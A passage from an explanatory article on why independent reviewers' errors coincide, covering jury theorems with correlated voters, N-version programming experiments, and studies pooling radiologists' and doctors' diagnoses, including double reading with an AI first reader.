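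They measured performance by a loss equal to the share of good items rejected plus β times the share of bad items accepted. Predictions that assumed independence accounted for 84.0% of the variation in this loss. A one-factor model, with the same latent correlation for every pair of members, accounted for 90.6%, and a model with a separate correlation for each pair accounted for 96.7%. The single shared influence therefore captured much of the dependence, but not all of it. The predictions that assumed independence scored high partly because the committees differed greatly in their members' individual error rates and in the thresholds and values of β applied to them.

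Among openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6. Repeated votes from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Expanding a committee of different models from 3 members to 25 reduced the loss by a modest 0.05 to 0.07 on three tasks, but slightly increased it in mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

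Allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases, but the benefit was fairly small. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with simple majority voting, 52.50 with a threshold chosen to suit the costs of the two kinds of mistake while assuming independence, and 50.77 with one that also allowed for correlation. More than four fifths of the improvement came from considering those costs, which an organisation can do without measuring any correlations.

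Even the results for language models call for some caution. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used to estimate the correlations, so the study doesn't establish that correlations measured on one kind of work carry over to another. Li and Hai also had to adjust about 77% of the committees' correlation matrices because they were not mathematically possible as first estimated.

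### The effective number of reviewers

For numerical estimates there is a simpler way to express the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* people make equally precise estimates and every pair of their errors has correlation *r*, the effective number, in the form that Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give, is

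n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of *n* correlated estimates has error variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of *k* independent estimates has σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number.

As *n* grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/r. With a correlation of 0.3, three people are worth 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3, almost the ceiling. Most of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from the first few people, and adding one whose errors are less correlated with the rest may help more than adding dozens of similar ones.

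Experts' answers can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasters. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures measure correlation between the experts' answers, not their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because their forecasts all rise and fall with the true values, so using these figures as error correlations in the formula would exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

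The effective number applies to averaged estimates, such as the size of a tumour in millimetres, not to votes. In the one-factor model with an error correlation of 0.29, the effective number would never exceed about 3.4 reviewers, yet a majority vote of even an unlimited number of reviewers is less accurate than one of three independent reviewers. The gap is larger under the pairwise-only assumption, where eleven reviewers can do worse than one. The effective number for a panel of voters therefore shouldn't be used to look up the panel's accuracy in a table for independent reviewers.

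### When large groups still reach the truth

Several theorems establish how much dependence between voters Condorcet's result for large groups allows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) credits Ladha (1992) with showing that the result holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the spread of the two voters' records.) Kaniovski notes that Ladha's condition allows less correlation as the group grows. Ladha and Berg later studied voters whose opinions spread by contagion. In one standard model of contagion, a large group remained more reliable than an individual but never approached certainty.

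Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a general condition that is sufficient for a large group to converge on the truth. It concerns the share of voters who are right, which varies from case to case. The group converges if the variance of this share becomes negligible compared with the square of the margin by which average accuracy exceeds one half. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity can stray far from its mean:

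chance that the majority is wrong ≤ variance of the share who are right / (average accuracy − ½)².

The inequality is useful because it holds for any pattern of dependence, including patterns that pairwise correlations don't reveal. In a very large group whose members are right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong on at most about 9% of cases if the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.3, that upper limit rises to 53%, which is too high to be useful. An organisation that knows only its reviewers' accuracy and the pairwise correlation of their errors can therefore be reassured by a weak correlation, but not by a moderate one.

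Peleg and Zamir also prove that convergence requires average accuracy to exceed one half by at least the variance that remains as the group grows. If no variance remains, average accuracy still must not settle below one half. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee convergence. In the one-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.5 and an accuracy of 80%, the remaining variance is about 0.05. The accuracy is far above the required 55%, but the majority is still wrong on 11.7% of cases.

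Lasting correlation doesn't always prevent convergence. Peleg and Zamir construct a group in which slightly more than half the members are always right and the errors of the rest can be correlated to any degree. The majority is therefore always right. The example is artificial, but it shows that correlation matters only if it can affect enough voters to swing the result.

Pivato extends the positive result to choices among more than two options and to many voting rules besides majority voting. His main condition is that the average covariance between voters falls towards zero as the group grows. This allows strong correlation within small clusters, such as people who influence one another in a sparse social network. Suppose 1,000 reviewers, each right 80% of the time, work in teams of ten, with an error correlation of 0.5 within teams and none between them. Only 0.9% of pairs are teammates,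 and by Chebyshev's inequality the majority is wrong on less than 1% of cases.

If all 1,000 people relied on the same few sources, the average correlation would not fall as the group grew. Pivato describes a result by Dietrich and List that such a group, however large, can't be more reliable than its sources.

Clusters can reduce accuracy more in a small group, where one of them may hold a majority. Suppose seven reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and five of them always give the same answer while the other two are independent. A direct vote is right 80% of the time, because the five always win. Pivato reports Owen's 1986 argument that an indirect vote can be more reliable in such situations. If the five had to share a single vote, the group would effectively have three independent voters and be right 89.6% of the time.

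## Why do reviewers who never confer still make the same mistakes?

Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make reviewers' errors coincide, even if the reviewers have never met and all work carefully, as happened with the faint cancers described earlier.

### How differences in difficulty make errors coincide

Suppose 90% of flawed cases are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing an easy case and an 80% chance of missing a hard one. On any given case, the reviewers err independently. A single reviewer then misses 12.5% of flawed cases on average (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%).

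Two reviewers both miss 0.25% of the plain cases and 64% of the hard ones. Averaged over both kinds in proportion to their numbers, they miss 6.6% of all flawed cases. This is about four times the 1.6% we would get by multiplying the overall miss rate of 12.5% by itself, because multiplication only works within each kind of case.

Reviewers who never confer still make the same mistakes because the same cases are hard for all of them, so a case that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be hard. Only 10% of flawed cases are hard, but 64% of those that get past the first reviewer are. The second reviewer therefore misses 53% of the cases that the first one missed. After two layers, 97% of the remaining flawed cases are hard, so a third layer only reduces the overall miss rate from 6.6% to 5.1%. Three layers whose errors were independent would miss 0.2%.

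In general, if *q* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular case, the share of flawed cases that two reviewers both miss is the average of q² across cases, and

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The first term on the right is the product of the two reviewers' average miss rates. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such reviewers both miss a case at least as often as that product, and they match it only if every case is equally hard. In this example the variance is about 0.051, which gives an error correlation of 0.46.

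The same thing happens in a majority vote. In the table, a voter has a 5% chance of getting a plain case wrong and an 80% chance of getting a hard case wrong.

| Number of voters | Right on plain cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall | Right overall if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
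| 7 | 99.98% | 3.3% | 90.3% | 99.4% |
| Very large group | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 100% |

Adding voters makes the majority vote more accurate on easy cases but less accurate on hard ones, where most voters are wrong. With five voters, accuracy on the easy cases can barely improve, so adding more slightly lowers overall accuracy.

Hard cases limit the accuracy of a large group's vote only if most reviewers get them wrong. If voters got the hard cases wrong 40% of the time instead of 80%, their errors would still coincide more often than independent errors would, but the majority of a large enough group would be right on every case.

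### The theory came from software

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to use majority voting to make software more reliable. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. Advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently don't necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and considered what share of their programs would fail on each input, which is the equivalent of *q* above. They proved that, even when failures are rare, programs drawn at random from the population fail independently, on average, only if this share is the same for practically every input.

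A simple illustration uses two similar coins that don't affect each other. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The discrepancy can be much larger when failures are rare. In one hypothetical population of programs, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. A vote among five programs would fail roughly a hundred times less often than a single program, but if failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

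The theorem concerns averages over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs might still fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee also had to invent their distributions of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

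Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program to avoid filtering out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. In two earlier experiments, researchers had treated an output as correct if two programs produced it, so they would not have noticed a shared error.

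The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent. Two of the tests each made eight programs fail. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, any given other program failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time. With independent failures, that rate would have been about 0.05%.

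Majority votes of three programs were still, on average, an order of magnitude more reliable than single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). If a vote fails whenever at least two of its three programs do, the counts imply that an average trio failed on about 37 tests in a million. The average single program failed on about 700, and a trio of independent programs would have failed on about one. Voting therefore prevented most failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining ones more than thirtyfold. Reliability also varied widely, and some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

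Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings that several people reached separately. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer worked with limited precision. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. People can therefore share a misconception without often being wrong on the same case.

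Students from both universities made each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, so geographic separation did not prevent them. The student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as others. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which supports the idea that difficulty caused the shared mistakes.

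Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily, so the faults that survive are disproportionately the shared ones. The two explanations are compatible, since the first layer in the earlier example also removed mostly plain cases. A reviewer of work that others have already checked should therefore expect the remaining errors to be harder to catch than average.

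The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result applied to all software or that N-version programming was useless. The experiment was also controversial, and in a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some of the method's proponents of misrepresenting what they had done.

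The experiment is relevant to human review because a program applies its programmer's understanding of the problem in the same way to every input. It doesn't get tired, look at other programs' answers or take less care because others are running too, so the coincident failures must come from the problem and from how people misunderstood it while working apart. The size of the effect may not carry over to human reviewers, because they also make random slips, which would weaken the correlation between their errors, and because these students were solving a problem, not checking someone else's solution.

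### When reviewers find different cases hard

Difficulty depends on the reviewers as well as the case. A disease may be hard to recognise for doctors who trained where it never occurs but easy for those who see it every month. If everyone on a panel has the same training, a gap in that training makes the same cases hard for all of them.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two reviewers A and B, whose chances of missing a case are q_A and q_B, the share of cases that both miss is

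(average of q_A) × (average of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B.

Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, the covariance can be negative, which is one way the negative error correlations described earlier can arise. Suppose A and B each miss 80% of the tenth of cases they find hard and 5% of the rest, as before, but no case is hard for both. They then both miss 1.0% of cases, compared with 1.6% if their errors were independent and 6.6% if they found the same cases hard. If half of the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B, they both miss 3.8%. They both miss fewer cases than they would with independent errors only if fewer than one in ten of A's hard cases are also hard for B.

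Littlewood and Miller's result is a good reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds, provided they are equally accurate. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a pair with different strengths can still miss more than a pair with similar strengths if one reviewer is much less accurate. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. A more cautious conclusion is that using different methods will probably reduce shared errors, but not to the level expected from independent reviewers.

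The benefit is also less certain for a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each find a tenth of cases hard, any two have half of their hard cases in common, and no case is hard for all three. A majority vote would be right 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 90.4% for three reviewers who all find the same cases hard, because there are more cases on which two reviewers are likely to be wrong and outvote the third. If the same reviewers worked as three layers, however, they would miss about 0.5% of flawed cases, compared with 5.1% for reviewers who all find the same cases hard, because every case is easy for at least one of them.

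### Shared evidence

Reviewers with different training may still rely on the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu modelled how this makes experts' numerical estimates agree. Each judge in their model takes a weighted average of several *cues*, such as medical test results, and adds some random noise:

estimate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + noise.

Here each *c* is a cue and each *w* is the weight the judge gives it. The correlation between two judges' estimates depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly each judge weights them, how similar the two judges' weights are, and how noisy the judges are.

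The correlation between the cues usually matters most. Suppose two test results have a correlation of 0.6, and one doctor relies entirely on the first test while the other relies entirely on the second. Without noise, their estimates also have a correlation of 0.6, even if the doctors never talk. In a simulation with eight moderately correlated cues, Broomell and Budescu found that differences in how judges weighted the cues had little effect on how closely their estimates agreed. However, the simulated judges all agreed on which four cues were most important, so the simulation didn't cover experts who fundamentally disagree about what to look at.

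Noise lowers the correlation between judges by making each of them less reliable. A reviewer whose answers rarely match anyone else's may have a fresh perspective or may just be guessing, and the correlation alone won't show which.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The average correlation between experts' estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across four groups, and the model's predictions were within about 0.08 of the observed values. This evidence is weakened by the small size of the groups and because Broomell and Budescu estimated the experts' weights and noise from the same judgments whose correlations they then predicted. The group whose statistics were second most correlated agreed less than the group whose statistics were third most correlated, so correlation between the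 statistics did not determine agreement by itself.

The model describes agreement between estimates, not shared error. Experts make the same errors when the evidence they share is incomplete or misleading. If a cancer doesn't show up on a mammogram, every reader will miss it, however differently they weigh what they can see.

### Independence given the particular problem

Difficulty, training and evidence are all common causes in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense. They argue that independence is plausible only when the particular problem is held fixed. The "problem" includes the correct answer and everything else that influences all the reviewers, such as the evidence and the circumstances in which they see it. Independence can still fail if the reviewers influence one another, but otherwise nothing is left to make their errors coincide.

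Under this argument, part of Condorcet's theorem still holds, because the binomial formula applies to each problem separately. Whether a larger group does better overall depends on the mix of problems.

Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which a vote is, on average, at least as reliable as a single program. Inputs that programs usually get wrong must be matched by at least as many that they get right just as often. For example, if voters get a tenth of cases wrong 80% of the time, there must be at least another tenth that they get wrong 20% of the time. For any size of group, the vote's accuracy on the two sets adds up to 100%, so voting gains as much on one set as it loses on the other. The voters in the table had no such balancing cases, which is why accuracy fell with more than five voters. If a tenth of the cases had a 20% error rate instead of 5%, accuracy would rise from 86.0%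 with one voter to 89.4% with three and 89.9% with five, and would keep rising toward 90%.

Under this argument, Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough group will almost certainly be right no longer holds. Instead, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems that most of its members would get right, plus half the share on which they would split evenly. Adding reviewers with the same training and evidence can't raise that limit, but better evidence might.

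Assuming that reviewers are independent given the problem also replaces an assumption that an organisation can test with one it usually can't. The organisation can measure reviewers' average accuracy, but it can't measure their accuracy on a particular problem unless many of them judge the same case under the same conditions. Independence given the problem is also hard to refute, because if errors coincide more often than expected, one can always suppose that the problems varied more in difficulty.

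Researchers looking at the same votes may therefore disagree about whether a panel is independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, recommend allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy before concluding that advisers are dependent. That makes sense when testing whether reviewers influence one another or share a bias. But a hospital that wants to know how many errors will get past two checks should include the effect of difficulty, because hard cases account for most of the errors that both reviewers miss.

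## How much does pooling separate expert judgments improve accuracy in practice?

Most research on pooled expert judgment uses simulated groups. Researchers take cases that many experts have already judged alone, draw a few of the experts at random, combine their answers by a fixed rule and compare the result with the known correct answer. These groups are usually more accurate than their average member, but the gain can be much smaller than it would be if the experts' errors were independent.

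### Mammograms under three voting rules

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of a test set of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist working alone flagged 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without it. The study pooled readings from groups of up to fifteen radiologists, using three different rules.

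Under the majority rule, a group recalled a woman if more than half of its readers flagged her. Under the quorum rule, the share of readers who flagged her had to reach a threshold halfway between the readers' average sensitivity and their average false-alarm rate. The weighted quorum rule also gave more accurate readers more weight, using the logarithm of their odds as described earlier. Wolf and colleagues set the thresholds and weights on half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half, repeating this 2,500 times for each group size.

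The majority, quorum and weighted-vote rules all caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than a single reader. It is hard for one reader to improve on both, because flagging more mammograms usually catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The quorum rule was more accurate overall than the majority rule, and weighting the votes helped slightly more. But the rules often lead to the same decision. With these readers' average error rates, the quorum rule's halfway threshold is about 55%, so a group of five needs three flags, just as in a majority vote, and a group of fifteen needs nine instead of eight.

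A quorum makes more difference when most readers miss the disease. If nine independent readers like those in the earlier example each catch 40% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, a majority vote would catch only 26.7% of the cancers. The threshold halfway between those two rates is 22.5%, so three flags out of nine are enough. With that quorum, the group would catch 76.8% of the cancers and wrongly flag 0.8% of healthy women.

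Wolf and colleagues also adjusted the threshold to hold one error rate near the single reader's level and see how much the other improved. The table compares their results for five readers with the independence benchmark, calculated by applying the binomial formula to the same average error rates.

| | One reader | Five readers, observed | Five readers, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers caught, with false alarms held at about 33.6%** | 76.2% | 86.1% | 93.8% |
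| **Healthy women flagged, with cancers caught held at about 76.2%** | 33.6% | 22.6% | 11.6% |

(To hold the fixed rate constant, the benchmark mixes groups that require two flags with groups that require three in the first row, and three with four in the second.)

The real groups therefore achieved a little over half of the possible gain in cancers caught, or half of the possible reduction in false alarms. Differences in ability between the radiologists don't explain the shortfall, because the benchmark for randomly drawn groups depends only on average error rates. The radiologists also can't have copied one another, because they worked separately. Some of the shortfall may come from choosing the threshold on one set of mammograms and testing it on another, but most of it probably comes from mammograms that nearly everyone finds hard.

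Larger groups also improved less than they would have if their readers had been independent. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about nine readers. With independent readers, going from nine to fifteen would still have reduced a majority vote's false alarm rate from 14.9% to 9.2%.

Five readings of every mammogram would be expensive, so Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two readers and bringing in a larger group only when they disagree. This would save a lot of work but, like arbitration, wouldn't catch a cancer that both readers missed.

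### When a group does worse than its best member

On average, Wolf and colleagues' groups were also more accurate than their best member. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) analyzed readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists and assessments of 108 skin lesions by 40 dermatologists. They found that groups beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but did worse than that member when the doctors' accuracy differed too much.

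The result held for groups of different sizes and for groups whose best members differed in ability. It also held for both rules tested, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes as a majority vote and a rule that adopts the most confident doctor's answer.

Kurvers and colleagues explain the result by counting how often the group overrules its best member, which helps when she is wrong and hurts when she is right. Three doctors voting by majority overrule the best one only when both of the others disagree with her. The table shows the effect for a doctor who is right 80% of the time, assuming that her errors are unrelated to her colleagues'.

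| Her two colleagues | Cases where the group overrules her correct answer | Cases where the group corrects her mistake | Accuracy of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent of each other | 7.2% | 9.8% | 82.6% |
| Each right 60% of the time, independent of each other | 12.8% | 7.2% | 74.4% |
| Each right 70% of the time, error correlation of 0.3 with each other | 12.2% | 11.1% | 78.8% |

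The last row shows that the group's accuracy depends on whether her colleagues tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as well as on how accurate each of them is. When they do share mistakes, they outvote her on more of the cases she gets right, and the group does worse than she does alone. The same colleagues would have improved on her decisions if they had erred independently.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018), a later study of lower-back images, gives a rough idea of how similar the members need to be. Thirteen raters, a mix of chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists, had judged 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality such as a tumour or fracture. Another fourteen had judged magnetic resonance (MR) images in three sets of 100, with four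 or five raters per set.

For the X-rays, the researchers simulated 250 groups of each odd size from three to nine. Every group had a higher Youden's index under majority voting than its average member. *Youden's index* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who can't tell abnormal images from normal ones. Specificity improved in every group. Sensitivity improved on average, but not consistently in groups of three and five. The largest gains came from going from one rater to three. For the MR images, all 24 possible groups of three also had a higher index than their average member.

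Kurvers and colleagues identified the best of three raters on 70% of the images, then compared that rater with the majority on the rest. The comparison is fair because an organisation can defer to its best reviewer only if it can tell in advance who that is. The majority did better when the average difference in Youden's index between pairs of raters was below about 0.17, and worse when it was above that. In a group of three, an average difference of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 0.26 between the best and worst rater.

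The figure of 0.17 is close to what the theory predicts. At the break-even point calculated earlier, the best of three independent raters is right 80% of the time and the other two are right two thirds of the time. If each rater does equally well on normal and abnormal images, the average difference in Youden's index is then 0.18. The agreement may be partly luck, since the prediction falls to 0.13 at the break-even point for a best rater who is right only 70% of the time. I wouldn't treat 0.17 as a general rule.

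An organisation with no record of its reviewers' accuracy can't apply the condition. Kurvers and colleagues recommend pooling in that case, because the organisation would probably otherwise rely on a reviewer of unknown quality, and groups reliably beat their average member. An organisation with good records could rely on its best reviewer, group people of similar ability, or weight their votes.

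### Pooling diagnoses from a long list of possibilities

Doctors diagnosing chest pain choose among many possible diagnoses, so a group of them may not reach a majority for any one. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, studied this problem with data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. The sample had 2,069 users and 1,572 cases. About 59% of the users were residents or fellows (doctors still in training), and 20% were students.

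Each user submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. Barnett and colleagues gave a user's first diagnosis a score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's scores across the group. If one doctor lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, and another lists only heart failure, heart failure scores 1.5 and pneumonia scores 1, so heart failure ranks first. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

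Individuals were correct on 62.5% of cases. Pairs were 12.5 percentage points more accurate, groups of five were 17.8 points more accurate, and groups of nine were correct on 85.6% of cases. Part of the improvement could come from groups producing longer lists, because a doctor who submits one diagnosis leaves two of the three places empty. But groups of nine still gained 19.7 points when each user contributed only one diagnosis and the group gave only one answer, so longer lists can't explain most of the improvement.

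The independence benchmark for yes-or-no votes doesn't apply to diagnoses, which have many possible answers. Nine independent voters who are each right 62.5% of the time would reach only 78.3% when choosing between two answers, less than the 85.6% that Barnett and colleagues observed. The difference doesn't mean that the doctors' errors were better than independent, because when wrong diagnoses are scattered across many answers, the right one can come out near the top even if most of the group missed it. A proper benchmark would need to account for how often doctors choose the same wrong diagnosis.

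Groups without a relevant specialist also beat individual specialists working in their own field. Pairs of non-specialists were correct on 77.7% of cases, compared with 66.3% for the specialists. Individual non-specialists were correct on 63.9%, so specialists had only a small advantage on these cases. The comparison included only 54 specialists and 166 cases, and it provides little evidence about problems where specialist knowledge makes a large difference.

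Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, criticised how Barnett and colleagues combined lists of diagnoses. Someone who knew the correct diagnosis had merged different names for it, but not different names for the same wrong diagnosis, which gave the correct one an unfair advantage when the scores were added. The method also couldn't work for a real patient, whose correct diagnosis nobody knows yet.

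Kurvers and colleagues instead used software to match each diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms that lists synonyms. They could match the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of the same 1,572 cases, each with answers from ten people. Accuracy for the top three diagnoses rose from 46% for individuals to 76% for groups of ten, so pooling still improved accuracy without the unfair advantage.

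The absolute figures are lower than Barnett and colleagues' partly because the software accepted only exact matches. It treated "sleep apnea" and "obstructive sleep apnea" as different diagnoses, and dropped about one in seven of the users' answers because it couldn't match them to anything. This may also exaggerate the benefit of pooling. Even when several members have the right disease in mind, a larger group is more likely to include someone who uses the exact term, so some of the 30-point gain may come from better wording rather than better diagnosis.

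Neither study shows how pooling would change treatment. A list that includes the right diagnosis may also include wrong ones, which could lead to unnecessary tests or harmful drugs.

Other groups of doctors and students show similar gains. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found that using the most common answer among five medical students raised diagnostic accuracy by 22 percentage points in simulated emergency cases. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found that pooling also improved accuracy among general practitioners.

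In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, non-experts working alone were right on 58.6% of images, groups of four on 64.9%, and groups of eight on 68.5%. A single expert was right on 68.4%, so it took eight non-experts to match one expert. This fits the earlier calculation that extra reviewers are a weak substitute for better ones.

### Making decisions more consistent

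Pooling also makes a decision depend less on who reviews the case. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found that combining five experts' decisions by majority vote reduced the variation in sensitivity between decision-makers by 52% for breast cancer, 54% for skin cancer and 41% for fingerprint analysis. Specificity and the amount of evidence needed to flag a case also became more consistent.

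Two independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time will disagree on 37.5% of yes-or-no cases. Two independent groups of five such reviewers, each deciding by majority vote, will disagree on 18.6%, because each group is right 89.6% of the time. A patient or defendant may reasonably consider the second arrangement fairer.

Pooling can make panels more consistent without making them more accurate. If reviewers are usually wrong about a certain kind of case, pooling makes panels agree more often on the wrong answer. An organisation that measured only the disagreement between its panels would mistake this for an improvement.

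### From groups on paper to live work

These experts worked separately, so they couldn't adopt a colleague's mistake. They also didn't know their answers would be combined, so they had no reason to leave the hard work to somebody else. The results therefore show what pooling can achieve when reviewers work independently and take as much care as they would alone. In practice, reviewers may be less independent or less careful, although they may also take more care over a patient than over a test image.

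Disease was also much more common in some of the test sets than in ordinary practice. One in six of the spinal X-rays showed a serious abnormality, as did about 30% of the MR images under the stricter definition and 57% under the looser one. The radiologists in Wolf and colleagues' study flagged a third of the healthy women, whereas the English figures given earlier imply that screening in England recalls only about 3%. Reviewers who expect to find disease may flag more cases, so their error rates in a test may differ from those in their normal work.

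The benefit per reading also depends on how common the disease is. With 9 cancers per 1,000 women, catching 86.1% instead of 76.2% would find about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened. Using five readers instead of one would take 4,000 extra readings to find that cancer.

The answers a study treats as correct may be wrong. For the spinal MR images, Kurvers and colleagues took the correct answers from two experienced radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements. If these experts and the raters all misread an image in the same way, the study would count the raters as right. The researchers got similar results when they excluded the six images on which the experts had disagreed, but this couldn't reveal mistakes on which the experts had agreed.

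The X-ray study's 250 simulated groups of each size are also weaker evidence than 250 independent groups would be, because they all came from the same thirteen people and many shared members. Simulating more groups from those thirteen would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other raters.

Barnett and colleagues called for tests in real clinical settings, where the time needed to collect several opinions also matters. Kurvers and colleagues cite a 2019 protocol by Fontil and colleagues for a randomised trial of a platform that would pool doctors' opinions in primary and urgent care. Such a trial can measure effects that studies combining doctors' answers on paper can't, including whether doctors would act on a pooled diagnosis that contradicts their own.

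## Does a second checker catch what the first one missed?

A second checker usually catches some of the first one's mistakes, but far fewer than the second checker's overall record would suggest. Figures from several studies of breast screening and medication checks imply that the second checker let through roughly 60% to 75% of the errors the first had missed. It is harder to tell how much of this happens because the cases are difficult and how much because the second checker has seen the first one's answer.

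### Second readings in Strasbourg

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examines what second readers do when they can see the first reader's marks. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each read mammograms from 220 women at a cancer centre in Strasbourg and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with one first reader's boxes on the screen. They could keep, dismiss or add boxes, and their decision was final.

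The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 1,760 double readings.

| What the first reader did | Readings | Second reader then got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
| Caught a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Correctly passed a healthy breast | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers missed 45 of all 368 cancers, or 12%. They missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed, but would have missed only about 6 of them if the two groups' errors had been independent.

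Difficulty probably explains some of this. The cancers that the second readers missed were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and a radiologist working alone might well have missed them too. But a second reader who sees an image with no box also knows that a colleague saw nothing wrong. Every second reader in the study saw the first reader's boxes, so the 62% includes both effects. Separating them would require a comparison group that read the same mammograms without boxes.

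The figure also pools AI and human first readings, which may hide a difference between them. Seven of the eight cancers the AI missed were masses, whereas the radiologists' misses included more asymmetries. If the AI and the radiologists tend to miss different cancers, a radiologist should catch a larger share of the AI's misses than of another radiologist's.

The 62% is also less precise than a count of 52 suggests, because some cancers are counted more than once. The AI missed 8 cancers, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader, so the 52 missed readings come from at most 23 different cancers.

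### Blind and non-blind reading in screening programmes

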